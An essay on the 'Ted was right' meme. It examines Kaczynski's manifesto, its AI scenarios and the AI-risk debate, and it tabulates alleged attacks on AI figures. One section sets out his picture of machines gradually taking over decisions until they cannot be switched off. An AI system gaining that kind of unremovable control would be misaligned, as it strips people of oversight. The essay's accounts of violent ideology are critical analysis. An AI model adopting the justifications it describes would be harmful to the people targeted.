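# "Ted was right": the Kaczynski meme in debates about AI

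## Kaczynski, his manifesto and the meme in AI debates

"Ted was right" is an internet slogan about Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. People post it under news of a new gadget, app or AI system, jokingly or in earnest, to say that Kaczynski's essay against modern technology has proved correct. In debates about AI, the slogan stands for the most extreme position on slowing or stopping technology. Some people defend it, while some of those who want AI built as fast as possible use it to discredit anyone who warns of the dangers. AI safety advocates, who try to reduce those dangers through research, law or a pause, reject it.

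### The man and the manifesto

Kaczynski was a mathematician who entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley before giving up his career in 1969. Between 1978 and 1995 he planted or mailed 16 bombs, most of them to universities and airlines, according to Gray (2022), a journalist who has written about his online following. The bombs injured 23 people and killed three. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* lists the dead as Hugh Scrutton, the owner of a computer store, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist. In 1995 Kaczynski sent newspapers an essay of about 35,000 words, "Industrial Society and Its Future" (the manifesto), and offered to stop the bombings if they printed it. Taylor (2023), in *'He might not be wrong'*, reports that he threatened to send another bomb "with intent to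 kill" if they refused. The Washington Post and the New York Times published the text jointly that September, on the advice of the attorney general and the director of the FBI. Kaczynski's brother David and David's wife Linda recognised the prose, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and received eight life sentences.

The manifesto opens with the sentence that now circulates as a joke: "The Industrial Revolution and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race." Kaczynski argued that a technological society makes people fit its needs, when it should fit theirs. In his view, people lose control over their own lives and become "engineered products and mere cogs in the social machine". They suffer psychologically, and many do not notice because they have absorbed society's rules so thoroughly that the rules have replaced their own selves, which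 he called "oversocialization". He believed that more technology would make this worse and that reform could not help, since the parts of technology that people like depend on the parts they dislike. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy. He concluded that only revolution would work. He harshly criticized the political left and called conservatives "fools" for cheering on the technology that was destroying the traditions they prized. As Gray points out, much of the analysis came from the French philosopher Jacques Ellul. A few passages concern intelligent machines.

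Someone who says "Ted was right" could be endorsing any of four claims, or all of them:

1. Technology does grave harm.
2. Its good and bad parts are inseparable, so reform fails.
3. People should bring down the industrial system.
4. Killing for that end is justified.

Kaczynski came to defend all four claims, but a person can easily accept some without the others. Plenty of people believe claim 1 about social media and never think about the other three. Getting from claim 1 to claim 3 requires something like claim 2, because a society that could keep antibiotics and drop whatever is doing the damage would have no reason to give up both. A person can also want the industrial system gone and still think murder is wrong.

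Most of the respectable praise for Kaczynski endorses only claim 1. Real Life's *ted talks* quotes two examples. Elliot Milco wrote in the religious magazine First Things in 2017 that Kaczynski "perceived something true about our society". Steve Chapman of the Chicago Tribune found the manifesto's foresight "a bit unsettling" and the bombings "beyond forgiveness". In a 2024 interview that Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* summarises, the economist Samuel Hammond granted that Kaczynski was prescient about the risks, but held that there are "still many degrees of freedom in how we design" the future. This contradicts claim 2, which the case for going backwards depends on.

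Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, concludes that Kaczynski's motive for the bombings was both personal and ideological, which seems right. In a 1971 journal entry, Kaczynski gave his motive as "simply personal revenge", but Fleming went through the papers that the FBI took from his cabin and quotes more of the same entry, in which he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what he thought it was doing to human freedom. Fleming also concludes that the ideology was directed against technology and owed almost nothing to environmentalism. Kaczynski's lawyers attributed the bombings to mental illness, and the prosecutors attributed them to hatred. MEL Magazine, in an article written when Kaczynski was nearly 80, more or less agreed with the prosecutors and called his higher purpose a "bogus cover story".

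In the same entry, Kaczynski wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything by his revenge. So in 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he was not yet offering claim 4 as a strategy. By 1995 he was using the bombs as leverage, offering to stop the killing in exchange for newspaper space.

### From a copied line to a Netflix film

In 2017 the Chicago Tribune anticipated the slogan with a column headlined "The iPhone X proves the Unabomber was right", which MEL Magazine later cited as an early sign of the mood. Around the same time, the manifesto's first sentence was becoming a copypasta, a block of text that people paste into conversations as a running joke. Know Your Meme's *What Does 'The Industrial Revolution And Its Consequences' Mean?* dates the spread of such anti-technology ideas in meme communities to the late 2010s.

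The meme grew in 2020 and 2021. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, links this growth to related memes such as "Return to Monke", a joke about giving up civilisation and living as apes. Its examples from Reddit include an image posted on 20 April 2020 with the caption "Mr Kaczynski is making a lot of sense". On 31 October of that year, another user contrasted "other girls on Halloween" with "me on Halloween", using the line about the Industrial Revolution in the second picture. The post received 11,000 upvotes in six months. A third joke, from that February, shows a cartoon character opening a parcel from Kaczynski, and it did equally well although it contains no opinion about technology.

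By September 2022, when Gray's essay first appeared, fans were calling Kaczynski "Uncle Ted" and describing people who had come round to his view of technology as "Ted-pilled" (the ending comes from the film *The Matrix*, where a red pill lets the hero see reality). Gray found such fans among right-wingers on the message board 4chan and "anti-woke" leftists on Reddit. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, then at Fox News, had also praised Kaczynski's "smart analysis" of large organisations in 2021, and the Senate candidate Blake Masters had recommended the manifesto on a podcast in March 2022.

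Kaczynski died in prison on 10 June 2023, aged 81, apparently by suicide. Know Your Meme's *Death Of Ted Kaczynski* (2023) records some of the reactions posted within hours. One tweet, "Rip Unabomber. You would have loved funko pops", had 997,000 views when someone took a screenshot of it. The tweet was ironic, since Funko Pops are mass-produced plastic figurines. The same day, Elon Musk replied "He might not be wrong" to a tweet that quoted the manifesto's first sentence.

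Those five words are a hedged reply to one sentence, which states only claim 1. Taylor's report in Fortune notes that Musk had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI. It also mentions his electric cars, his rockets, his brain-chip company and his plan for a rival to ChatGPT. Somebody who accepted claims 2 and 3 would be unlikely to run those businesses. The reply still mattered for the meme because the richest man in the world had now repeated it, and nobody could be certain whether he meant it as a joke or an opinion.

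The New York Times Magazine's *The Strange, Post-Partisan Popularity of the Unabomber* (March 2025) begins with a retired FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, rereading the treatise he had first studied as evidence in 1995. The "post-partisan" in the title fits what Gray had described three years earlier. In August 2026, Netflix released the trailer for *Unabomber*, a thriller with Jacob Tremblay and Russell Crowe. *Unabomber Trailer Explores Ted Kaczynski's Harvard Origins* (Murray, 2026) gave the premiere date as 25 September. The film follows Kaczynski from his time as a 16-year-old student and experimental subject at Harvard to his years as a terrorist, according to *Netflix unveils first look at new thriller Unabomber* (Barnes, 2026).

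### How the joke works

Suppose someone pastes the manifesto's first sentence under an advertisement for a chatbot. On its own, the sentence commits the poster to claim 1. But readers who recognise it also know that Kaczynski wanted to bring down the industrial system and killed people, and the post would be neither funny nor shocking without that knowledge. The poster gets the thrill of claims 3 and 4 without asserting either. The poster can tell a friend who objects that it was a joke, or that it was only about phones, and can play along with a stranger who replies in earnest.

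MEL Magazine sums up the attitude as "haha just kidding… unless?" and finds some sincerity even in joking endorsements of Kaczynski's methods. Current Affairs' *The Tragedy of the Unabomber* (2023) looked at teenagers on TikTok who joke about being "Tedpilled" and gave up on telling which were sincere, guessing that it was a bit of both. Both accounts are impressions formed by reading a lot of posts, without any counting. I would not expect counting, at least of upvotes, to do much to separate sincere support from joking.

 

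The votes don't show why 11,000 people approved of the Halloween picture. Some may hold all four claims, many may hold the first, and a good number may have just liked the picture.

A few fans say plainly where they stand. One Reddit user, whom Gray quotes, wished that "Uncle Teddy" had published the manifesto without the terrorism: "Then we could openly endorse it". The user rejects claim 4, though partly for public relations reasons, and overlooks Gray's correct point that the manifesto found a large audience only because of the bombs. Other fans are defiant about the killings because they want to offend people.

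### The /acc memespace

The habit of sorting people by how fast they want technology to advance began with another half-joke, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. He later admitted that the post was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. "Accelerationism" comes from the philosopher Nick Land, whose theories Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* gives as the movement's source. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded an AI hardware company.

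Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. The founders of e/acc say they favour work on making AI safe and reliable, but object to using fear as a guide to policy.

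Accelerationists called their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". The New Atlantis defines a decel as a proponent of a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, defines decels as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers" and lists them beside "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "safetycels", who want safety first. Under these definitions, the insult can apply to both a cautious engineer and someone who wants the whole economy to shrink.

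Labels multiplied on the friendly side too. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoots of e/acc and quoted a tweet from 7 September 2023 teasing fans about them: "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". The best-known related label is d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and the idea is to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power.

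Verdon has said that the old culture war was between left and right and that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". If that is the new division, everybody has a place on one line, running roughly from e/acc through d/acc to people who want AI regulated, then those who want a pause, then "Luddites" who want no AI, and so on to the slow end. Kaczynski suits the slow end because he wanted to go back, while everyone else on the line is arguing about how fast to go forward. He is also famous enough for jokes to use only his first name.

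Charts that print his name at that end are hard to find, and most of the evidence for the usage is commentary. In his 2025 essay *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Woodhouse wrote that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, "could have been written by Ted Kaczynski". He meant this as a sign that the worry had become respectable, since serious AI researchers had written the scenario. Other writers make the same comparison as an accusation.

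The charts that do exist are usually squares. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a forum post from just after Forbes named Verdon, gives each faction a corner. One corner groups "AI Luddites", reactionaries, people protecting their jobs and critics of AI's ethics as those who demand a pause, a stop or red tape. None of the four corners names Kaczynski. *The AI Compass* (Willison, 2026) describes a quiz of the same name that circulated in June 2026. Its 29 questions place a person among 30 types, on one axis from good to bad and another from overhyped to transformative. The types include the Luddite, the conscientious objector and the doomsday prepper, as disassociated's *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026) notes. The quiz has no axis for speed, and is more informative as a result. A person who thinks AI is a useless fad and a person who thinks it could kill everyone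 might both vote to stop it, but the quiz puts them far apart because they believe nearly opposite things about it.

Kaczynski moves about on such charts, in any case. MEL Magazine found images that spread him over every quadrant of the ordinary political compass.

The single line shows how much slowing a person wants but not what they want slowed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A signatory could support that pause and also want more vaccines, more nuclear power and cheaper rockets. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of all industrial technology. The line puts these positions side by side, with Kaczynski's a little further along, as though his were a more extreme version of the signatory's.

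People who get called decels have objected to the label. A writer in 404 Media's *marc andreesen manifesto says ai regulation is a form of murder* expected to be called one for criticising Andreessen, and professed to love hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch. TodePond's *e/acc towards what?* argues that "less acceleration" was never the demand, and that the debate should be about where the acceleration leads.

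Claim 2 separates Kaczynski from his neighbours on the line, the campaigners for a pause. Asking for a pause on one kind of AI assumes that a society can stop one technology and keep the others, and Kaczynski's whole case for revolution depends on that being impossible. On this point the campaigners are closer to Buterin, who wants to choose which technologies to speed up. Buterin ran nine small Twitter polls that asked people to choose between delaying advanced AI by a decade for everyone and letting a single group monopolise it. In each poll, most respondents chose the delay. Twitter polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but anyone who voted for the delay and also likes d/acc has two places on the line. Musk does too, since he signed the letter and also builds rockets.

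## The case that Kaczynski was right about AI

People who mean the slogan sincerely can cite better passages than the line about the Industrial Revolution. In paragraphs 171 to 179 of the manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed 27 years before ChatGPT, Kaczynski considered what would happen if industrial society survived its troubles and computer scientists built machines that were better than people at everything. He also considered what would happen if the computer scientists failed, and he disliked every outcome he described.

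### The manifesto's AI scenarios

In one of Kaczynski's scenarios, machines make their own decisions. He expected this to happen gradually, not through a robot uprising or a deliberate handover of power. As society grows more complicated and machines more capable, people let the machines make more of the decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep everything running are too complex for people to make. Nobody can then switch the machines off, because people depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". It is hard to say where anyone in this story goes wrong, because each step is an improvement even though the steps together leave people without control.

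If people instead stay in charge, Kaczynski thought, "a tiny elite" would control the large systems, as he believed it already did in 1995, but it would have better techniques for managing the public and would no longer need its labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might feed everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and give the discontented "treatment". Even this last outcome horrified Kaczynski, because people would be "reduced to the status of domestic animals". He believed that people need to have a goal, work for it and reach it, which he called the power process. A person who is fed, housed and amused by machines has nothing important left to work for.

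Kaczynski did not think people would be much better off if AI failed to replace all human work. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, and a growing number of people would be unable to learn any skill employers wanted. Those with jobs would need more and more training and have to be more and more docile. Or machines might do all the important work while people kept busy shining each other's shoes and driving each other around in taxis, which he called "a thoroughly contemptible way for the human race to end up". He concluded that people should "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

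### Why he thought reform would fail

A reader who finds all this plausible could still ask for better laws. Kaczynski tried to rule that out in paragraphs 121 to 141. He began with claim 2, that the parts of technology depend on one another, but the more interesting part of his argument is about how people come to adopt a technology.

His example was the car, which began as an option and became a requirement without anyone deciding that it should. The first cars took nothing away from people who preferred to walk. Once there were many cars, governments brought in traffic laws, licences and driving tests. Then cities changed shape, until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their work and shops. They had to drive or rely on public transport, and even those who had never wanted a car spent much of a walk waiting at traffic lights.

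Kaczynski thought that many technologies follow this course and that people can rarely stop them at the start, since each one looks good by itself. He wrote that it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. Once the whole economy depends on a technology, it is too late to stop it. His account of machines taking over decisions follows the same pattern. The futurist Danaylov (2025), in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?*, connects Kaczynski's picture of technology as a single system with today's arguments over whether anyone can control powerful AI. Danaylov calls the bombings "monstrous and inexcusable".

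Kaczynski expected any legal barrier to give way eventually. He argued that scientists work for a reward, while their opponents work to prevent a loss, which is discouraging. After a victory, most of the opponents would relax while the scientists carried on with their research. He compared the public to a landowner whose stronger neighbour repeatedly demands land and settles for half of what he asked, until he has all of it. Kaczynski even thought overthrowing the whole system would be easier than permanently restraining one part of it, because people will sacrifice much more for a revolution than for a regulation.

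He added an argument about competition in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, a book he wrote in prison and published in 2016. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) summarises the argument as saying that groups that restrain their use of a technology lose ground to groups that do not. Kaczynski's example was energy: people who use only renewables leave more fossil fuel for their competitors. Moen, a philosopher who rejects Kaczynski's conclusions, accepts much of this argument and agrees that technological progress is an arms race. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that pauses while its rivals carry on. This argument is the best part of the case because it explains how people who fear a technology could go on building it.

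Anyone who accepts all this has little reason to campaign for a pause on AI. Kaczynski insisted that revolutionaries must have no goal except eliminating modern technology, since any other goal would tempt them to keep some of it. A strict follower could welcome a pause because it would inconvenience the industry, but could not regard it as a solution.

### Kurzweil and Joy

Two well-known technologists brought the AI passages to their colleagues. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and an enthusiast for intelligent machines, quoted Kaczynski in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the quotation there and discussed it in his 2000 Wired essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy described handing friends the book, letting them read the passage and watching their reactions as they found out who had written it. The opening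 pages of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, now include that anecdote. Joy's trick worked because the reasoning sounded respectable until readers learned who wrote it, while the meme depends on Kaczynski's name from the start.

Joy called the bombings "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He was especially worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because nobody could foresee their uses and they might be able to wipe out humanity. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research and keep the rest of technology, so he rejected claim 2 as well as claim 4.

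### The forecasts in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (Sagar, 2026) reports that within a week a letter by Kaczynski had gone viral because he predicted in it that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

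A letter that goes viral just as events bear it out is evidence of Kaczynski's foresight only if there is a dated original. Without one, its spread shows only the mood of November 2026. The case for his foresight doesn't depend much on the letter, though, because in 1995 he had already imagined machines that "do all things better than human beings," which would include mathematics.

He might not have mourned, either. In another letter, Kaczynski wrote that pure mathematics was "only a game" and that he could not understand why mathematicians were content to spend their lives on it. But his theory of the power process fits how some of them have reacted to AI. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who cried after OpenAI published hundreds of AI results in October: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of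 Cornell spoke of "enormous grief", though on some days he was also exhilarated. If people find fulfilment in working towards a goal, a machine that reaches it first can take that fulfilment away, even while human knowledge grows.

Other mathematicians expect the profession to survive in a different form. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that people will still be needed for understanding, judgment and explanation, and they want to respect colleagues who choose not to use AI. They also write that mathematics could no longer be practised in the old way even if AI progress stopped today. This is very close to the argument about the car, since a mathematician who never uses AI now works in a field that has been changed by other people's use of it.

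The proof is also a small test of the drift towards dependence. Nobody was going to read 17 million lines, so people relied on other programs to check them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) recounts that the proof then shrank to 300,000 lines and even to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians began to understand it. So people started to catch up with a result they had accepted without understanding. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a proof, unlike an economy, stays the same while people study it. Still, switching off AI in 2026 would be expensive and disruptive but far from suicidal, since hospitals and farms managed without large language models in 2021.

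It has become easier to believe in the machines Kaczynski postulated, which outdo people at everything. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign, and said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it to be solved in 2035. He thinks the methods should extend to anything that can be reliably tested, including making better AI. If he is right, the machines may be close, but that doesn't settle whether people would drift into dependence on them, as Kaczynski expected.

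His forecasts about work look weaker so far. Most people of working age still have work, and Thompson, who takes the mathematicians' grief seriously, does not believe that AI will wipe out hundreds of millions of jobs in the next five years. Kaczynski expected the least able workers to become surplus first, though he made that prediction for a world in which AI had failed. Instead, some of the best-trained people alive were among the first to grieve, before waiters. He also imagined that displaced people might drive taxis, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities.

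Kaczynski's forecasts about AI are hard to score because his scenarios cover AI that escapes human control, AI that stays under it and AI that never arrives, so he could not have been wrong about whether it would come. He did commit himself to the claims that every plausible outcome is bad, and that if the system lasted another 40 to 100 years, people would be far more dependent on large organisations and partly engineered to fit them. That puts the deadline between 2035 and 2095, so the forecast that matters most to his case is still open. He deserves credit for describing gradual dependence so clearly in 1995, although, as Danaylov points out, the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen the same trend long before.

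### From harm to collapse

Even if claim 1 is true and AI will do grave harm, claim 2 still needs its own argument. Kaczynski's example of medicine shows that good technologies depend on other technologies, but not that they depend on the harmful ones. A hospital depends on chemistry for its drugs, but it doesn't need the nerve gas that chemists can also make.

Governments have sometimes restricted one technology and kept the rest. In the manifesto, Kaczynski listed the thinning of the ozone layer among the problems whose outcome nobody could know, but governments had already agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to phase out the chemicals responsible. They largely did so, and people kept using refrigerators. Kaczynski's argument left room for this, since he accepted that people can give up a technology when something more advanced replaces it, and that society might solve its environmental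 problems because the system needs them solved.

The harder cases are technologies that have no substitute and could greatly benefit a cheat. Most countries complied with the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge programme. Kaczynski's favourite example was the genetic engineering of human beings, which he thought no law could hold back for long. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Kaczynski would answer that the technology still exists and that the rules will give way one day, and they may. AI is probably harder to restrain than either biological weapons or human genetic engineering, because so many people want to buy it, but that is a reason to work harder on restraining it. Kaczynski needed claim 2 to hold for technology in general, and it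 doesn't.

He also judged reform and revolution by different standards. He argued that reform fails because no law is permanent. But when he considered whether an industrial society might grow back after his revolution, he said there was no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. He could say that 500 years is much longer than most laws last, which is true, but then the test is how long a restriction lasts rather than whether it is permanent.

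Competition is an even bigger problem for the revolution than for a pause. A pause would require rival companies and governments to hold back on only one product, while Kaczynski's plan would require every country to give up everything from tractors to modern armies. As Moen points out, any country that refused would gain an advantage over the others. Kaczynski saw this problem and suggested that revolutionaries might favour free-trade agreements, so that the world's economies would fall together. He also hoped that a collapse in the United States would cause a crisis everywhere else. He conceded that dictators might dominate the world as a result, and called this "a risk that has to be taken".

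Then there are the deaths. Kaczynski admitted that many people would die in a sudden collapse, because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when industry was only beginning, and more than eight billion are alive now, so the dead could number in the billions. He offered three replies:

- The system may well break down anyway, and the longer it grows, the worse the breakdown will be.
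- Freedom and dignity matter more than a long life.
- Industrial society might cause as much suffering by surviving as by collapsing.

Kaczynski's claim about an eventual breakdown would be a serious argument if he had shown that a breakdown was likely, but he said only that it might happen. People can reasonably choose freedom and dignity for themselves, but his revolutionaries would be making that choice for billions of others.

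Moen's main criticism is that Kaczynski's comparison of suffering counts the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski wrote that "primitive man" could accept the risk of disease "stoically", because disease is nobody's fault, while modern people suffer from dangers that others have imposed on them. Moen asks why people today could not be stoical too. If natural harms and technological benefits hardly count, industrial society is bound to lose the comparison, and any amount of suffering is worth it to escape. Moen challenges Kaczynski's admirers to defend that way of counting or to reach the same conclusion without it.

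An admirer could take the second course with a stronger argument than any Kaczynski gave. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, were going to kill everyone, a collapse that killed most people would be the lesser disaster. Kaczynski declined to guess what such machines would do. The argument holds only if nothing short of collapse could stop people from building superintelligence. This is the least proven form of claim 2, and billions of lives would depend on whether it was true.

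Claim 4 has even less support. Kaczynski wrote that his revolution "may or may not involve physical violence", and that revolutionaries could not bring down the system unless it was already in deep trouble. By his own account, then, killing the owner of a computer store could not have brought down the system. David Skrbina, a philosopher who exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and called him "a revolutionary for our time", does not endorse his calls for violence, as Moen notes.

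## The charge that people worried about AI risk think like Kaczynski

Unlike Skrbina, most people who warn about AI have never praised Kaczynski, but critics still compare them with him. Some say that "doomers" make the same predictions he did, and others say that they share his premises. After an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, it also became common to argue that talk of extinction drives unstable people to violence, whatever the speakers intend. Each of these charges needs different evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

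### The same predictions

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, published an essay called "The Unabomber was an AI doomer, obviously" after Kaczynski died in 2023. It summarises the manifesto's AI scenarios and says they will sound very familiar to anyone who follows current worries about AI. The manifesto's themes of dependence on machines, control by an elite and a surplus of workers are all common in writing about AI risk.

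The essay also compares Kaczynski's forecast with what happened. In 1995, the year of the manifesto, Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* also predicted that automation would take people's jobs, and 28 years later more people had jobs than ever. The essay concludes that anyone who now expects AI to end work is repeating a failed forecast and should explain what has changed. This is a serious argument, but nearly all of its evidence comes from before AI could hold a conversation. It also has no bearing on extinction, which Rifkin didn't predict.

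The essay's advice on policy is weaker. It grants that Kaczynski was right about pollution but says he was wrong to oppose technologies, such as nuclear power, that could reduce it. It argues that heavy regulation of AI would similarly make control by an elite more likely, and that "technological stasis is almost never the answer". One reader commented that society could pause a single very dangerous technology and carry on with fusion reactors and organ printing. The reader is right, since a campaign to pause AI doesn't ask for all technology to stop.

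The predictions are also less alike than the title suggests. The typical extinction warning is about a superintelligence that kills everyone while pursuing its own goals. In the manifesto, people come to depend on the machines, but the only exterminators are ruthless members of the human elite. Fear of an elite that controls AI is also common among accelerationists, and the essay takes that risk seriously. If resembling Kaczynski were enough to discredit somebody, it would discredit people on both sides.

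Climate campaigners have faced the same tactic. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation, put Kaczynski's face on a billboard near Chicago with the caption "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within about a day, after an outcry. The billboard relied on guilt by association, since Kaczynski's belief in global warming is not evidence against it. Putting him at the slow end of a spectrum of opinions about AI is no better as an argument, unless the critic adds something like the essay's point about failed forecasts.

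### The same premises

In a November 2026 article, Sagar goes beyond the similarity between forecasts and blames a "deadly rationalism". According to the article's caption, anyone whose worldview is "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's has made a serious mistake somewhere. His main example is Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. Mangione had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas on the book site Goodreads in January 2024. According to Sagar, Mangione complained in private journals that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing would put off "normies" and that targeted assassinations were needed instead.

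Sagar points out that Kaczynski and Mangione both excelled at mathematics or computing and came to believe that human beings are badly adapted to modern technology. He doesn't think such talents inevitably make someone a killer, and he accepts that we will probably never know how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione.

The charge contains a good argument. If a set of premises leads to a monstrous conclusion, at least one of them must be false, and anyone who accepts most of them should find out which. AI safety advocates should worry most about sharing a way of reasoning with Kaczynski. Suppose somebody believes that AI will kill eight billion people, that only the number of deaths matters in ethics, and that disgust at a conclusion is never a reason to doubt it. That person could convince himself that almost any act was justified. Some critics go further and argue that all sincere doomers would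 be violent, but the worry about reasoning doesn't depend on that claim.

It is a mistake to count the premises two people share without considering which ones they are. A doctor and a poisoner can agree about everything a drug does to the body and differ on only one premise, whether the patient should live, but nobody would say that something has gone seriously wrong with the doctor. A campaigner for a pause on AI shares claim 1 with Kaczynski, at least as it applies to AI, but needs none of the other three. *The Unabomber's Ethics* finds that Kaczynski's theory relies on several "highly implausible" premises but that some of his worries deserve attention, and someone can share those worries without accepting the premises.

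Fear of extinction also does not require the belief that Sagar finds in both men's writings. A person could feel perfectly at home with cities, smartphones and video games and still expect superintelligence to be lethal.

The charge is an argument when the critic names a premise, shows that AI safety advocates hold it, and explains what is wrong with it. A few advocates may well hold something close to "only the number of deaths matters", and that view would be flawed even if Kaczynski had never lived. Without a named premise, the claim that advocates are "only a few premises away" is guilt by association, like the Heartland billboard.

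### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticised AI doomers, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, both made the causal charge after the attack on Altman's home. The argument is that when famous researchers tell millions of people that AI will soon kill them and their children, they can foresee that a few listeners may be ill, isolated or desperate enough to act, even though almost everyone else carries on as before.

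Jordyn Abrams, who researches extremism, makes a more careful version of the charge. Abrams thinks an increasingly dangerous narrative about AI has already contributed to violence, and wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism". Abrams advises relying on "facts and not fear". People who have studied the evidence and concluded that extinction is likely would find this hard to do, because the facts as they see them are frightening.

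Unlike the other two charges, this one can be tested against particular people. If it is right, we would expect some attackers to have been motivated by texts about AI causing human extinction. If the comparison with Kaczynski is also apt, we would expect some of those attackers to have read him too. The table lists four cases.

Most of the detail in the Altman case comes from an affidavit by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, and from an interview with the suspect that Longview Investigations, a journalism outfit, had recorded in January. Fox News reported that Mangione had pleaded not guilty and had not yet been tried. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* is the source for the note left in Indianapolis, and it stresses that the courts have yet to decide the allegations. Because of the threat in November 2025, OpenAI told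 staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

| Case | Alleged act | Stated motive | Link to Kaczynski | Link to writing on AI extinction | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi Mangione, 4 December 2024 | Shot and killed Brian Thompson, head of UnitedHealthcare | Striking a blow against the health insurance industry | Reviewed his ideas and criticised his choice of victims | None in the stated motive | Pleaded not guilty; no trial as of December 2025 |
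| Threat to OpenAI, November 2025 | A man formerly with the protest group Stop AI reportedly spoke of harming staff | None made public | None reported | Had belonged to a group that warns of extinction | No arrest announced at the time |
| Indianapolis, early April 2026 | Shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor | A note reading "No Data Centers" | None reported | None reported | Allegations undecided when the Counter Extremism Project wrote |
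| Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, 10 April 2026 | Threw a firebomb at the home, then tried to break into the headquarters | Stopping AI and "our impending extinction" | None in the affidavit or the interview | Credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy | Pleaded not guilty in state court; federal charges pending as of July 2026 |

The last two links do not clearly occur together in any of the four cases. Mangione had read Kaczynski, but his stated grievance was about health insurance. The Altman suspect had absorbed the argument that AI threatens human extinction, but his Discord username, "Butlerian Jihad", came from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Four cases are too few to show that nobody combines the two.

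The Altman suspect does have an indirect connection to Kaczynski, though, through Luigi Mangione. When a Longview reporter asked the suspect what he meant by a post about violence, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". If the accounts of both men are accurate, Mangione took an interest in Kaczynski and concluded that he had chosen the wrong victims, and the Altman suspect then took Mangione as a model. By then, what remained was mainly the idea of killing carefully chosen people, without Kaczynski's theory of technology.

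### The Altman suspect

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is the best evidence for the charge that arguments about AI risk lead people to violence. He told Longview that the arguments of Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy, three prominent voices on AI risk, were "what really got me into it", and that the other side mostly lacked good answers. According to Villalobos, he was carrying a document in which he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and called for others to commit crimes too. Part of the document was about the danger of extinction. Nobody was hurt.

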